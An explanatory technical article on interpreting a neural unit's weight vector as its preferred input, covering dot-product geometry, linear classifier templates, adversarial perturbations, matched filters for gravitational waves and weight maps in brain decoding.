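# Reading a unit's weight vector as the input it responds to most

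## What a dot product measures, and which input maximises it

An artificial neural network consists of many units, or neurons. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a corresponding weight and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task. Anyone with access to the trained network can inspect its weights, but they will learn very little from several million numbers alone.

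A unit has exactly one weight for each number it receives, so its weights have the same shape as its input. If the input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a researcher can arrange the unit's 784 weights in a 28-by-28 grid and view them as an image. Among all inputs of equal length, the unit responds most strongly to the one that points in the same direction as its weights. The image therefore shows the unit's preferred input, meaning the input that maximises its response under a stated constraint, here fixed length. How useful the image is for understanding the unit depends heavily on the constraint and on whether the unit ever receives inputs similar to the preferred one.

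### Units and their scores

Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of lecture notes, defines a unit in two steps. First comes a weighted sum:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The numbers x₁ to xₙ are the input x, and w₁ to wₙ form the weight vector w. The bias b is another trained number, which shifts the total up or down. The total z is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies an activation function f, and f(z) is its output. Ng uses the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), another common choice, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

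A dense layer consists of such units, each of which receives the layer's entire input. If the weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W, the layer computes f(Wx + b), so reading one unit means reading one row of W. In the first layer, each row has one entry per pixel or other element of the raw data. In later layers, the entries correspond to the previous layer's outputs, so a row is no longer obviously a picture of anything.

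Leave the bias and the activation function aside for now. What remains is the dot product of w and x, written w · x, which can go by the name of the unit's score. If w and x are arrows from the origin, and the length ‖x‖ of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, then

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two arrows. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, take this identity as their starting point. It separates two things that the score runs together. The cosine measures alignment: it is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The other factor that depends on the input is simply how long the input is.

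A unit's dot product depends on the input's length as well as its alignment with the weights. Suppose the weight vector is w = (3, 4), which has length 5. The input (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, points in the same direction as w and scores 5. The input (1, 0) also has length 1, but its cosine with w is only 0.6, so it scores 3. Lengthening this second input to (10, 0) leaves the cosine at 0.6 but raises the score to 30, six times that of the perfectly aligned input.

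### The best input of a given length

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that w · x can never exceed ‖w‖ ‖x‖. The proof takes a few lines. Split x into a multiple of w and a remainder r at right angles to w:

x = c w + r, with c = (w · x) / ‖w‖²

Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖x‖² = c²‖w‖² + ‖r‖² = (w · x)² / ‖w‖² + ‖r‖²

Since ‖r‖² cannot be negative, (w · x)² is at most ‖w‖² ‖x‖². They are equal only when r is zero, so that x is a multiple of w. The score is then positive only if the multiple is positive. For the input (1, 0), the part along the weights is (0.36, 0.48), of length 0.6, and the remainder r is (0.64, −0.48), of length 0.8. Only the part along the weights contributes to the score.

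So among inputs of a fixed length ρ, the highest possible score is ρ‖w‖, and only ρw/‖w‖, the weight vector rescaled to length ρ, reaches it. Ng asks which 10 by 10 pixel image of length at most 1 maximises the score, and the answer sets each pixel to the corresponding weight divided by ‖w‖. This image has length exactly 1, because stretching a shorter input with a positive score would raise the score. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues posed the same bounded-length question in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) for units deeper in a network, where no such formula exists.

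Without a constraint, no input is best, because scaling the input up can always raise the score. On the example unit, (3, 4) scores 25 and (30, 40) scores 250. Any claim that a unit responds most to a particular input therefore depends on a constraint, whether or not the author states it.

### What other constraints do to the answer

*Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), a monograph on searching large collections of vectors, offers a picture that works for any set of allowed inputs.

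*Foundations of Vector Retrieval* describes a plane at right angles to w that starts far out along w and sweeps in towards the origin. The first allowed input it touches has the largest dot product with w. If the allowed inputs fill a ball, that input is the point straight out along w, and if they fill a box, it is generally a corner.

Real inputs often have a fixed range, which confines them to a box. Suppose both coordinates are brightnesses between 0 and 1. The score is a sum of one term per coordinate, so the best input has a 1 where the weight is positive and a 0 where it is negative. For w = (3, 4), the best input is (1, 1), which scores 7. It is not a multiple of w, and the best multiple of w that fits in the box, (0.75, 1), scores only 6.25. For w = (3, −4), the best input is (1, 0), which scores 3. No positive multiple of this w fits in the box, because its second coordinate would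 be negative.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives a general formula for the input that maximises the dot product when the limit is on the input's length, its largest coordinate or the sum of its absolute values. The first three rows below apply this formula to the example, and the last row covers the brightness box.

| Constraint on the input | Best input for w = (3, 4) | Score | Best input for w = (3, −4) | Score |
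|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| Each coordinate between −1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 7 | (1, −1) | 7 |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | (0, 1) | 4 | (0, −1) | 4 |
| Each coordinate between 0 and 1 | (1, 1) | 7 | (1, 0) | 3 |

If each pixel in an image is limited to a fixed range, the input that maximises the dot product is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. This input preserves the signs of the weights but not their sizes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) applies the same reasoning to small changes in an existing input. If no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, the score rises most when ε is added where the weight is positive and subtracted where it is negative. The increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can grow in proportion to the number of pixels. The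 score of a large image can therefore rise a lot while the image looks almost the same and does not come to resemble the weights.

Restricting pixels to a fixed range guarantees that a best image exists. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, point out that pixel images form a bounded space, on which any continuous response has a maximum. The main attraction of constraining the input's length instead is that the best input is then the weight vector itself, up to scale. There is no mathematical reason why this constraint should be the right one for a given set of data, and a constraint based on the data's covariance (how the coordinates vary together) generally gives yet another answer.

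### High scores and close matches

The word "template" suggests resemblance: the input that matches best ought to be the one that looks most like the template. The course page *Minimum-Distance Classifiers* uses the word in just this way, with distance as the measure of error. The link between distance and score comes from multiplying out the square:

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 w · x + ‖w‖²

The last term is the same for every input. If all inputs have equal length, the first term is constant too, and the input with the highest score is the one nearest to w. If lengths differ, the input with the highest score can be the farthest from w. Of the three inputs scored earlier, (10, 0) has the highest score and lies farthest from (3, 4), at a distance of about 8.1, whereas (0.6, 0.8) lies at a distance of 4. An input identical to the weights scores 25, less than the 30 of (10, 0). Ram and Gray (2012),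 in *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures*, point out that in database search a vector need not be its own best match under the dot product.

In some settings, all inputs have the same length. In *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992) compared ordinary units with units that respond to the distance between the input and a stored centre. They showed that, for inputs of length 1, a sigmoid unit is also a distance unit, whose centre lies along its weight vector, and concluded that the weights are equivalent to templates. One of their examples is NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text. Its 203 inputs form seven groups of 29, one group per letter position, and exactly one input in each group is 1 while the others are 0, so every input vector has length √7. Maruyama and colleagues saw no simple way to extend the argument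 to inputs of unequal length.

Photographs are an obvious case of inputs with unequal lengths. In *Patch Matching*, a set of lecture slides, Collins shows that a plain grey patch scores its brightness times the sum of the weights, so doubling the brightness doubles the score. For w = (3, 4), a blank patch of brightness v scores 7v. Collins then looks for a piece of one Mars rover photograph, the template, in a second photograph of the same scene. With raw pixel values, the highest score is in the wrong place. Subtracting the template's average value from it helps, because a blank patch then scores 0, but the highest score is still in the wrong place. When Collins subtracts each patch's own average and rescales both patches to equal length, the highest score is in the right place.

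Lewis's *Fast Normalized Cross-Correlation* describes an efficient way to do this rescaling at every position in an image. A plain dense unit doesn't rescale its inputs, so brightness and contrast directly affect its score unless something earlier in the network evens out the lengths of those inputs.

One input can also be compared with several templates. *Linear Discriminants*, a course page, shows that the nearest template is the one with the largest value after taking its dot product with the input and subtracting half the template's squared length. A unit's bias can supply this correction, which is −12.5 for w = (3, 4), but ordinary training doesn't specifically push the bias towards that value.

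### Very different inputs with the same score

Adding any vector d at right angles to w leaves an input's score unchanged, because w · d = 0 and so w · (x + d) = w · x + w · d = w · x. For w = (3, 4), one such vector is (4, −3). Adding ten times that vector to (0.6, 0.8) gives (40.6, −29.2), which is about fifty times as long and almost at right angles to w, but both inputs score 5.

With two inputs, the points of equal score form a straight line. With 784 pixels, they form a flat surface of 783 dimensions, and the score changes only along the one remaining direction, which is that of the weight vector. The preferred input is the shortest of all the inputs that share its score. With weights (3, 4), for example, the shortest input that scores 5 is (0.6, 0.8). But many other inputs also score 5, so a high score by itself is weak evidence that an input looks like the weights.

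Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, show that these surfaces stay flat when each unit applies an activation function to its own sum. They also studied networks in which the units of a layer inhibit one another, measuring the responses of 100 units, each on 600 flat slices through the space of images, with 54 million presentations for each network size. In nearly all the slices relevant to the data, the surfaces curved outwards, away from the origin, so the response dropped as the input moved sideways from the weight vector, which does not happen with a dense unit.

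### Bias and activation function

Restoring the bias adds the same number to every score, so the order of the inputs doesn't change. A strictly increasing activation function also preserves the order. For example, the sigmoid turns scores of 3 and 5 into about 0.953 and 0.993, which are closer together, but (0.6, 0.8) still scores higher than (1, 0).

ReLU increases only above zero. If the example unit has a bias of −4, the pre-activations of (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) become 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, and the preferred input stays the same. With a bias of −6, however, even the best input of length 1 has a pre-activation of −1, so every input of that length produces an output of 0, although the weights still identify the one with the highest pre-activation. The argument also assumes a single dot product per unit, which excludes the gated units of many language models, where each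 unit's output depends on two dot products.

### Filters, patterns and templates

A weight vector is a template when read as a picture of the input with the highest response. The same vector is also a filter, which extracts a wanted quantity from the data. A pattern, by contrast, is the direction in which the data change when the wanted quantity changes. The filter and the pattern can differ when the data contain a distractor, which is structured variation that carries no information about the wanted quantity.

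Suppose that a quantity s adds s × (1, 0.5) to the input, and that a distractor of strength d adds d × (4, 3). A unit with weights (3, −4) outputs exactly s whatever the value of d, because the weights' dot product is 1 with (1, 0.5) and 0 with (4, 3). Both coordinates of the pattern (1, 0.5) are positive, but the second weight is negative, which cancels the distractor. Someone who read the weights as a template would conclude that the unit detects a high first coordinate together with a low second one.

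Reading a unit's weights as a picture therefore raises the questions of which input of a given length maximises the dot product, whether that input can occur, and whether it is what the unit detects in real data. For the weights (3, −4) and a length of 1, the input is (0.6, −0.8), which cannot occur if the coordinates are brightnesses, because brightness cannot be negative. What the unit detects depends on the data it receives. It recovers s when the distractor is present, but the same weights would measure a contrast between the two coordinates in data where they vary independently.

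## Linear image classifiers and their class templates

A linear image classifier has a single layer with one unit per class, and every unit receives the raw pixels. Each unit's weights therefore form a picture, called the class template, in the same format as the input images.

A common test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including ships, horses, frogs and cars. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) write the classifier as a matrix of ten rows and 3,072 columns, plus ten biases. For MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, the ten rows have 784 weights each.

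For each class k, the classifier computes a score zₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ. The softmax function then turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

### What the rows look like

To display a row as an image, one can rescale its weights to the range of pixel values, so that the lowest weight becomes black and the highest full brightness. In a blue patch, the weights are higher for the blue channel than for red and green.

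*CS231n Notes 1.2* (2017), a copy of notes from the same Stanford course, describes several CIFAR-10 templates. The horse template seems to have two heads, one at each end, because the training images include both left-facing and right-facing horses. The car template is a red blur. For ships, the notes suggest positive weights in the blue channel at the sides of the image, where water often appears. Clawdemy's *Telling pictures apart with one score, linear classifiers*, an online lesson, describes the ship template as a fuzzy blue-and-grey ship on blue water and the frog template as a faint green smear.

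These pictures are recognisable, but the classifier is poor. According to Clawdemy, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 40%, where guessing would give 10%. Part of the ship template shows the sea, so a photograph of empty water would get much of the same score.

The method works better on simpler images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a linear classifier trained only to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the images.

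### Why training makes rows out of images

Suppose the current training image x belongs to class c. Training tries to raise the logarithm of the probability of that class:

log p_c = z_c − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

If the score zₖ rises slightly, the second term grows at the rate pₖ. The first term changes only if k is the correct class. The slope of log p_c with respect to zₖ is therefore yₖ − pₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score in turn depends on the weights through wₖ · x, whose slope with respect to wₖ is x. One training step of size η thus makes the change

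wₖ ← wₖ + η (yₖ − pₖ) x

The University of Edinburgh course notes *Softmax regression* derive the same rule and point out that every class's weight vector moves parallel to the input. If a photograph of a ship gets a probability of 0.6 for ship, 0.3 for aeroplane and 0.1 for the other eight classes combined, the step adds 0.4η times the photograph to the ship row. It subtracts 0.3η times the photograph from the aeroplane row and a total of 0.1η times the photograph from the other eight rows.

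The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also applies with the roles of w and x exchanged. For a fixed input x, the weight change of a given length that most increases w · x is in the direction of x.

Older learning rules do the same thing more crudely. In Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky's *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a digit classifier learns by adding the inked pixels to the weights of the correct class and subtracting them from the weights of the class the network guessed. Grosse's *Linear Classification* describes the perceptron, an early two-class classifier that adds the whole training image to its weights or subtracts it from them, but only after a mistake.

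After many steps, each row is its starting value plus a weighted sum of training images:

wₖ = wₖ(start) + η Σₜ (yₖₜ − pₖₜ) xₜ

The sum runs over every presentation of a training image, so an image that appears in twenty passes through the data contributes twenty terms.

The first step already explains much of what the templates look like. Suppose all weights and biases start at zero, so that every class has a probability of 0.1, and suppose the step averages over a training set with equally many images per class. The result is

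wₖ = (η/10) (μₖ − μ)

where μₖ is the average image of class k and μ is the average of all images. The average horse has a head at each end, and so does this first template. Later steps give more weight to images that the classifier still gets wrong, since yₖ − pₖ is close to zero for an image that it classifies correctly with high confidence.

The formula's first step subtracts the average of all images, so the car template can turn red merely because cars are redder than the other classes. White cars could be more common than red ones and still barely affect the template's colour. *CS231n Notes 1.2* takes the red as a hint that CIFAR-10 contains more red cars than cars of any other colour, but the template's colour alone can't show this.

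When a row looks like an image, the resemblance comes from the particular coefficients that training produces. With other positive and negative coefficients, the same 50,000 photographs could add up to practically any pattern of 3,072 numbers, including one that looks like static. Training may also leave some weights unchanged. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, every term in the sum is zero there, so without a penalty on the weights, the pixel keeps its random starting weight.

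### Tracing a score back to training images

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, used the weighted sum to ask which training images contribute to a network's output on a new image. The mathematics dates from the 1960s, and it applies to any linear layer trained by gradient descent. Taking the dot product of the sum with a new input x gives

wₖ · x = wₖ(start) · x + Σₜ eₖₜ (xₜ · x)

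where eₖₜ is the coefficient of training image t in row k. Each training image thus affects the score in proportion to its own dot product with the new image.

The main test used a network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained on MNIST for 3,000 steps of 128 images. All 384,000 inputs to each layer were stored. The network classified 97% of the test images correctly. Many training 6s had large dot products with one test image of a 6, but some 0s had dot products with it that were as large or larger.

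Irie and colleagues then added up the dot products for each class. In the first layer, where the stored inputs are raw images, the class with the largest total matched the network's answer for 75% of the images that the network classified correctly and 50% of those it misclassified. In the last layer, the figures were 85% and 60%.

These totals show which stored images resemble the new one, but they leave out the coefficients eₖₜ, so they don't distinguish a training image that raised a class's score from one that lowered it. The method also needs a record of the whole training run, so it can't be applied to a finished network, and the storage required grows with every training step.

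Another experiment trained a network on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case, it mistook a clear 1 for a 3. The stored images with the largest total in the last layer were dresses, which are labeled 3 in Fashion-MNIST. A unit's weights can therefore include images unrelated to what a researcher thinks the unit detects. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) later applied the same identity to study how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

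### Only the differences between rows matter

Adding any vector v to all ten rows leaves all ten probabilities unchanged. Every score changes by v · x, so every exponential in the softmax formula is multiplied by exp(v · x), and this factor cancels.

Adding the same picture of a cat to every row would not change the classifier's answer on any image, but if the picture were bright enough, all ten templates would look like cats. Subtracting the ship row from every row would also leave the answers unchanged, but the ship template would be blank. McCormick (2014) makes the same point about a digit classifier, which can still work by learning nine weight vectors if the tenth is fixed at zero.

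Changing v changes a single row's preferred input but not the probabilities, so that input is not a property of the classifier's behavior. The difference between two rows does not depend on v. For two classes, the University of Edinburgh's *Softmax and robust regressions* shows that the probability of class 1, ignoring biases, is the sigmoid of (w₁ − w₂) · x.

Published templates look like ships and horses rather than arbitrary pictures because of how the classifiers are trained. For each training image, the coefficients yₖ − pₖ add up to zero over the ten classes, so a training step never changes the sum of the ten rows. If the rows start at zero, they always add up to zero, and each one shows how its class differs from the average of the ten. This is a sensible choice of v, but it comes from the training procedure, and the data don't require it.

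### What two classes have in common disappears

Suppose the images of two classes form round clouds of equal size, which means that each class has a normal distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction. Let their averages be μ₁ and μ₂. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

(‖x − μ₂‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖²) / 2σ²

Multiplying out the squares removes ‖x‖² and leaves

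((μ₁ − μ₂) / σ²) · x + (‖μ₂‖² − ‖μ₁‖²) / 2σ²

For a softmax classifier, the log odds of class 1 over class 2 are (w₁ − w₂) · x + b₁ − b₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two classes' rows of the weight matrix. If the images in each class follow a Gaussian distribution around the class average, with independent pixels that all have variance σ², the best w₁ − w₂ is the difference of the class averages divided by σ².

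With three pixels, the class averages might be (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.9). Their difference is (0.8, 0, −0.8). The middle pixel gets no weight because it is equally bright in both averages, even though a drawing of either class would include it.

*Example of Learning*, a transcript of one of Hinton's lectures, describes a case from handwritten digit recognition. A 7 and a 9 have similar lower halves, so the weights there do little to tell them apart. The useful difference is at the top, where a 9 has a loop and a 7 has a horizontal bar. The template for a class therefore depends on the other classes it must be distinguished from.

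Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, compared the formula with trained classifiers for 3s and 7s. They used a support vector machine (another kind of linear classifier) and the published weights of a softmax-type classifier. Both weight vectors looked like the average 3 minus the average 7.

This agreement depends on the data and the training. Correlated noise changes the best weights even when the averages stay the same. Tanay and Griffin also show that turning a weight vector far towards a direction in which the images hardly vary can have little effect on the classifier's answers. In their example, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Turning the weights from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the classifications, but it would change the picture of the weights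 almost completely.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, limits this, so a clean template is partly a result of the penalty. When Tanay and Griffin made the penalty very strong, the weights approached the difference between the averages. When the penalty was very weak, the weights tilted towards low-variance directions and overfitted the training data.

### One row for many poses

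The two-headed horse is an example of a preferred input that doesn't occur in the data. Let L and R be pictures of a horse facing left and a horse facing right, both of length 1, and suppose for simplicity that they are at right angles. A row equal to L + R gives each horse a score of 1. The blend of the two, rescaled to length 1, scores √2, or about 1.41. The blend also scores higher than either horse at other angles, as long as the two pictures differ. So the horse unit responds most to a horse with two heads, even though its purpose is to detect horses with one head.

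Sometimes no row of weights can separate two classes. Grosse considers two patterns, A and B, each with 4 lit pixels out of 16. Either pattern can appear in any of 16 positions, wrapping around at the edges of the image. If a linear classifier puts all 16 versions of A on one side of its threshold, it must put their average there too, because the score of an average is the average of the scores. To separate the patterns, it would have to put the average of B on the other side, but the two averages are the same image, with 0.25 at every pixel.

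Hinton and colleagues conclude that handwritten digits vary in ways too complicated for one rigid template per shape, and that a network has to learn the features that make up a digit. *CS231n Notes 1.2* suggests that a hidden layer could help a network recognize cars. One hidden unit might detect green cars facing left, another might detect blue cars seen from the front, and a further unit could combine their outputs.

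### Small changes that reverse the answer

Now suppose that someone may change each pixel of an image by at most ε and wants to raise a score as much as possible. The best change is again ε times the sign of each weight, and the score rises by

ε (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

For a choice between two classes, w is the difference between their rows. With 784 pixels of brightness 0 to 1, weights of average size 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score changes by 784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 9.8. This would lower the correct class's probability from 99% to about 0.5%. If all the weights were equal in size, a random pattern of +0.25 and −0.25 would typically change the score by only about 0.35, because most of the pixels' effects cancel.

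*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the exact amount each pixel has to move to reverse a score when there is no bias. This amount is 2|w · x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and half of it brings the image to the boundary between the classes. In the example, a probability of 99% corresponds to a score of about 4.6, so the image reaches the boundary once every pixel has moved by 0.12.

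*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested such changes, known as adversarial perturbations, on real classifiers. With ε = 0.25, the error rate on 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A softmax classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the changed images, with an average confidence of 79%. People could still read the digits easily.

The paper attributes the effect to the number of pixels, since many small changes add up. Tanay and Griffin object that the score of an ordinary image also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and found that the change needed to fool the classifier was no less visible than before. More pixels make a well-chosen change more powerful relative to random noise, but not relative to the difference between a real 3 and a real 7.

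Sources also disagree about what the perturbation looks like. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that people wouldn't readily connect it with 3s and 7s, whereas Tanay and Griffin see the average 3 minus the average 7. This may be partly because they are looking at different pictures. The first paper's perturbation contains only the signs of the weights, so a pixel with a tiny weight counts as much as one with a large weight. Tanay and Griffin look at the weights themselves and move images along them.

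*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks behave less linearly along adversarial directions than along random ones, which contradicts the explanation that they are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are nearly linear.

For a linear classifier, adversarial perturbations are consistent with the claim that a class's weights are the highest-scoring input of their length. The perturbations follow from the same dot product under a different constraint. But they show that a high score doesn't imply resemblance, since a 7 can get a high score for 3 while still looking like a 7.

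Whether that happens depends on the classes. Tanay and Griffin built a task in which the left half of every image is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained weights were near zero on the left and roughly equal on the right, so the template showed exactly what the classifier detected. Moving a black-sided image along these weights turned its right half grey and then white, making it a genuine member of the other class.

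## Matched filters and brain decoding

Class templates for horses and cars look blurry because each row of weights has to cover many different photographs. Finding one signal of known shape in noisy data is simpler, and the weights that do it best are called a matched filter. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, these weights are an exact copy of the signal.

### The best weights for a known signal

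Suppose that the data x contain either noise alone or a signal s plus noise, and that the noise averages zero. The signal, when present, adds w · s to a unit's output. The noise makes the output fluctuate with variance wᵀΣw, where Σ is the noise covariance: a square table with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The best weights maximise the signal-to-noise ratio:

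SNR = (w · s)² / wᵀΣw

White noise has the same variance σ² in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates, so wᵀΣw equals σ²‖w‖². If θ is the angle between w and s, then

SNR = ‖s‖² cos²θ / σ²

The length of w cancels, and the ratio peaks when w points along s. Among inputs of a given length, the unit then responds most strongly to the signal it has to detect.

For correlated noise, let B be the symmetric matrix for which BB = Σ, and let u = Bw. Then w · s = u · (B⁻¹s) and wᵀΣw = ‖u‖², which gives

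SNR = (u · B⁻¹s)² / ‖u‖²

This has the same form as the white-noise case, with B⁻¹s in place of the signal. The best u therefore points along B⁻¹s, and since w = B⁻¹u, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹s

up to scale. Engineers call multiplication by B⁻¹ whitening, because it turns the noise white. A matched filter for correlated noise amounts to whitening both the data and the signal and then taking an ordinary dot product.

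The weights Σ⁻¹s can look quite unlike s. In the first section's example, the signal had the pattern (1, 0.5) and a distractor moved the data along (4, 3). Add white noise of variance 1 to both coordinates, and let the distractor grow:

| Distractor's variance along (4, 3) | Best weights, with the first set to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 | (1, 0.30) |
| 9 | (1, −0.45) |
| Very large | close to (1, −1.33) |

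The last row gives the direction of (3, −4), the filter that cancels the distractor completely. When the distractor's variance is about 3.1, the second weight is zero, although the second coordinate contains half as much signal as the first.

### Gravitational-wave template banks

Physicists use matched filters to search for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time that merging black holes send out. The shape of the wave depends on the masses and spins of the black holes, so physicists need a bank of templates. They take the dot product of the data with each template and report a candidate if the largest result exceeds a threshold.

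Yan, Avagyan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks*, point out that this procedure is already a neural network. The templates, all of length 1, are the rows of the weight matrix, the biases are zero and the last step takes the maximum. They call this network MNet-Shallow. A second version, MNet-Deep, computes the maximum with further layers of ReLU units, using the identity

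max(a, b) = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) + ReLU(a − b)

Before training, both networks give exactly the same output as the template bank, and every first-layer row is a waveform.

For one known signal in white Gaussian noise, training could not improve on the matched filter. The data are exp((s · x − ‖s‖²/2) / σ²) times as probable with the signal as without it. This ratio rises with s · x, so no other test misses fewer signals at the same rate of false alarms. With many possible signals, the corresponding ratio averages such exponentials over all of them, and the largest dot product only approximates that average. Using the largest dot product also means that the region classified as noise must be convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A convex region suits white Gaussian noise but may not suit the noise in a real detector.

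Yan and colleagues tested the networks on about 385 hours of data from one LIGO detector. They added simulated mergers of black holes of 40 to 50 solar masses to some of the 0.3-second segments. The template bank's performance levelled off at about 1,000 templates, and they compared the networks with its best results with 10,000. The networks started from 1,000 templates. After training on 2.62 million segments, both missed fewer signals than the template bank at the same false alarm rate, and MNet-Deep did slightly better than MNet-Shallow. When they trained MNet-Shallow for the masses that were hardest to detect, it beat the bank on those and roughly equalled it on average.

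The clear advantage appeared at false alarm rates above 0.005%. At 0.005%, a search over consecutive 0.3-second segments would raise a false alarm about every 100 minutes. The data came from a 25-day period with five confirmed events, so a working search needs a far lower rate. Training also weakens the guarantee that the rows are waveforms, which made them readable, because it changes them in whatever way improves detection.

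### Weights as brain maps

Neuroscientists use similar weighted sums to decode brain activity. Their data come from many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp in electroencephalography (EEG) or small blocks of tissue, called voxels, in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). A linear decoder might predict from these channels whether a person is looking at a cat or a dog. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) concludes that if the decoder succeeds on new recordings, the recorded region contains information about the picture. Many researchers have gone further and plotted the weights on an image of the brain, taking large weights to mark the places involved.

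In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) argue that such maps can be badly wrong. They imagine a surgeon who uses one to decide where to cut, then removes healthy tissue and misses the tissue that matters.

In their simplest example, channel one records the wanted signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and channel two records only the distractor:

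x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Weights of (1, −1) recover the signal s perfectly. On a map of absolute weights, the two channels look equally important, although channel two contains none of the signal. The decoder needs channel two to remove the heartbeat from channel one.

A minus sign does not reliably identify the distractor. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a hypothetical case from brain scans of children. Head motion lowers one measured connection between brain regions and raises another, so that the first equals a cognitive score minus motion and the second equals motion alone. Adding the two recovers the score, so both weights are +1.

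A second example from Haufe and colleagues has a larger weight on the channel without the signal. The data form two classes, with averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel one differs between them. Within each class, the noise has variance 1.02 in channel one, variance 0.15 in channel two and covariance −0.30. The signal is the difference between the averages, (3, 0), and the matched-filter formula gives

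Σ⁻¹s = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

This is proportional to (1, 2). The denominator, 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30², is the determinant of Σ. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier that is optimal for these data, gives the same direction.

In the simulated data, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for channel one, 0.04 for channel two, and 0.92 for the weighted sum x₁ + 2x₂. Channel two helps because its noise predicts the noise in channel one. When channel two is 1 too high, channel one is on average 0.30/0.15 = 2 too low, and adding 2x₂ offsets this error. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, while the difference between the class averages remains 3.

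### From filter to pattern

The weights in these examples are correct filters, but they don't show where the signal is. For that, Haufe and colleagues convert the filter w into a pattern a:

a = Σₓw / Var(w · x)

Here Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, including the signal. Entry j of Σₓw is the covariance between channel j and the decoder's output. Dividing it by the variance of the output gives a slope, the average change in channel j when the output rises by 1. Haufe and colleagues derive the formula by writing the data as x = a(w · x) + ε and requiring that the remainder ε be uncorrelated with the output, which only one vector a satisfies.

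The two-class example makes an easy check. If the classes are equally common, the gap between their averages adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel one, which becomes 3.27. For w = (1, 2),

Σₓw = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

The output variance is w · Σₓw = 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67. Dividing Σₓw by this variance gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly leaves out channel two. If the signal and the distractor are uncorrelated in each case, the same conversion turns the heartbeat filter (1, −1) into (1, 0) and the first section's filter (3, −4) into (1, 0.5).

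A filter and its pattern point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Neither condition is likely to hold in brain recordings, where neighbouring channels pick up much of the same activity.

### The pattern as a preferred input

The pattern is also a preferred input, under a different constraint. Ordinary length treats all directions alike, even if the data vary widely in one and hardly at all in another. One can instead measure length relative to the data, by fixing

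xᵀΣₓ⁻¹x = ρ²

When length is measured by covariance, a step in a direction in which the data hardly vary counts as long. If the data are Gaussian with mean zero, all inputs with the same covariance length are equally probable.

To find the best x, let C be a symmetric matrix with CC = Σₓ, and write x = Cv. The constraint becomes ‖v‖ = ρ, and the score becomes w · x = (Cw) · v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best v points along Cw, so the best x points along CCw = Σₓw, which is the direction of the pattern.

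With the weights (1, 2), the two ways of measuring length rank the same two directions differently:

| Direction of the input | Score at ordinary length 1 | Score at covariance length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the filter | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0), the pattern | 1 | 1.63 |

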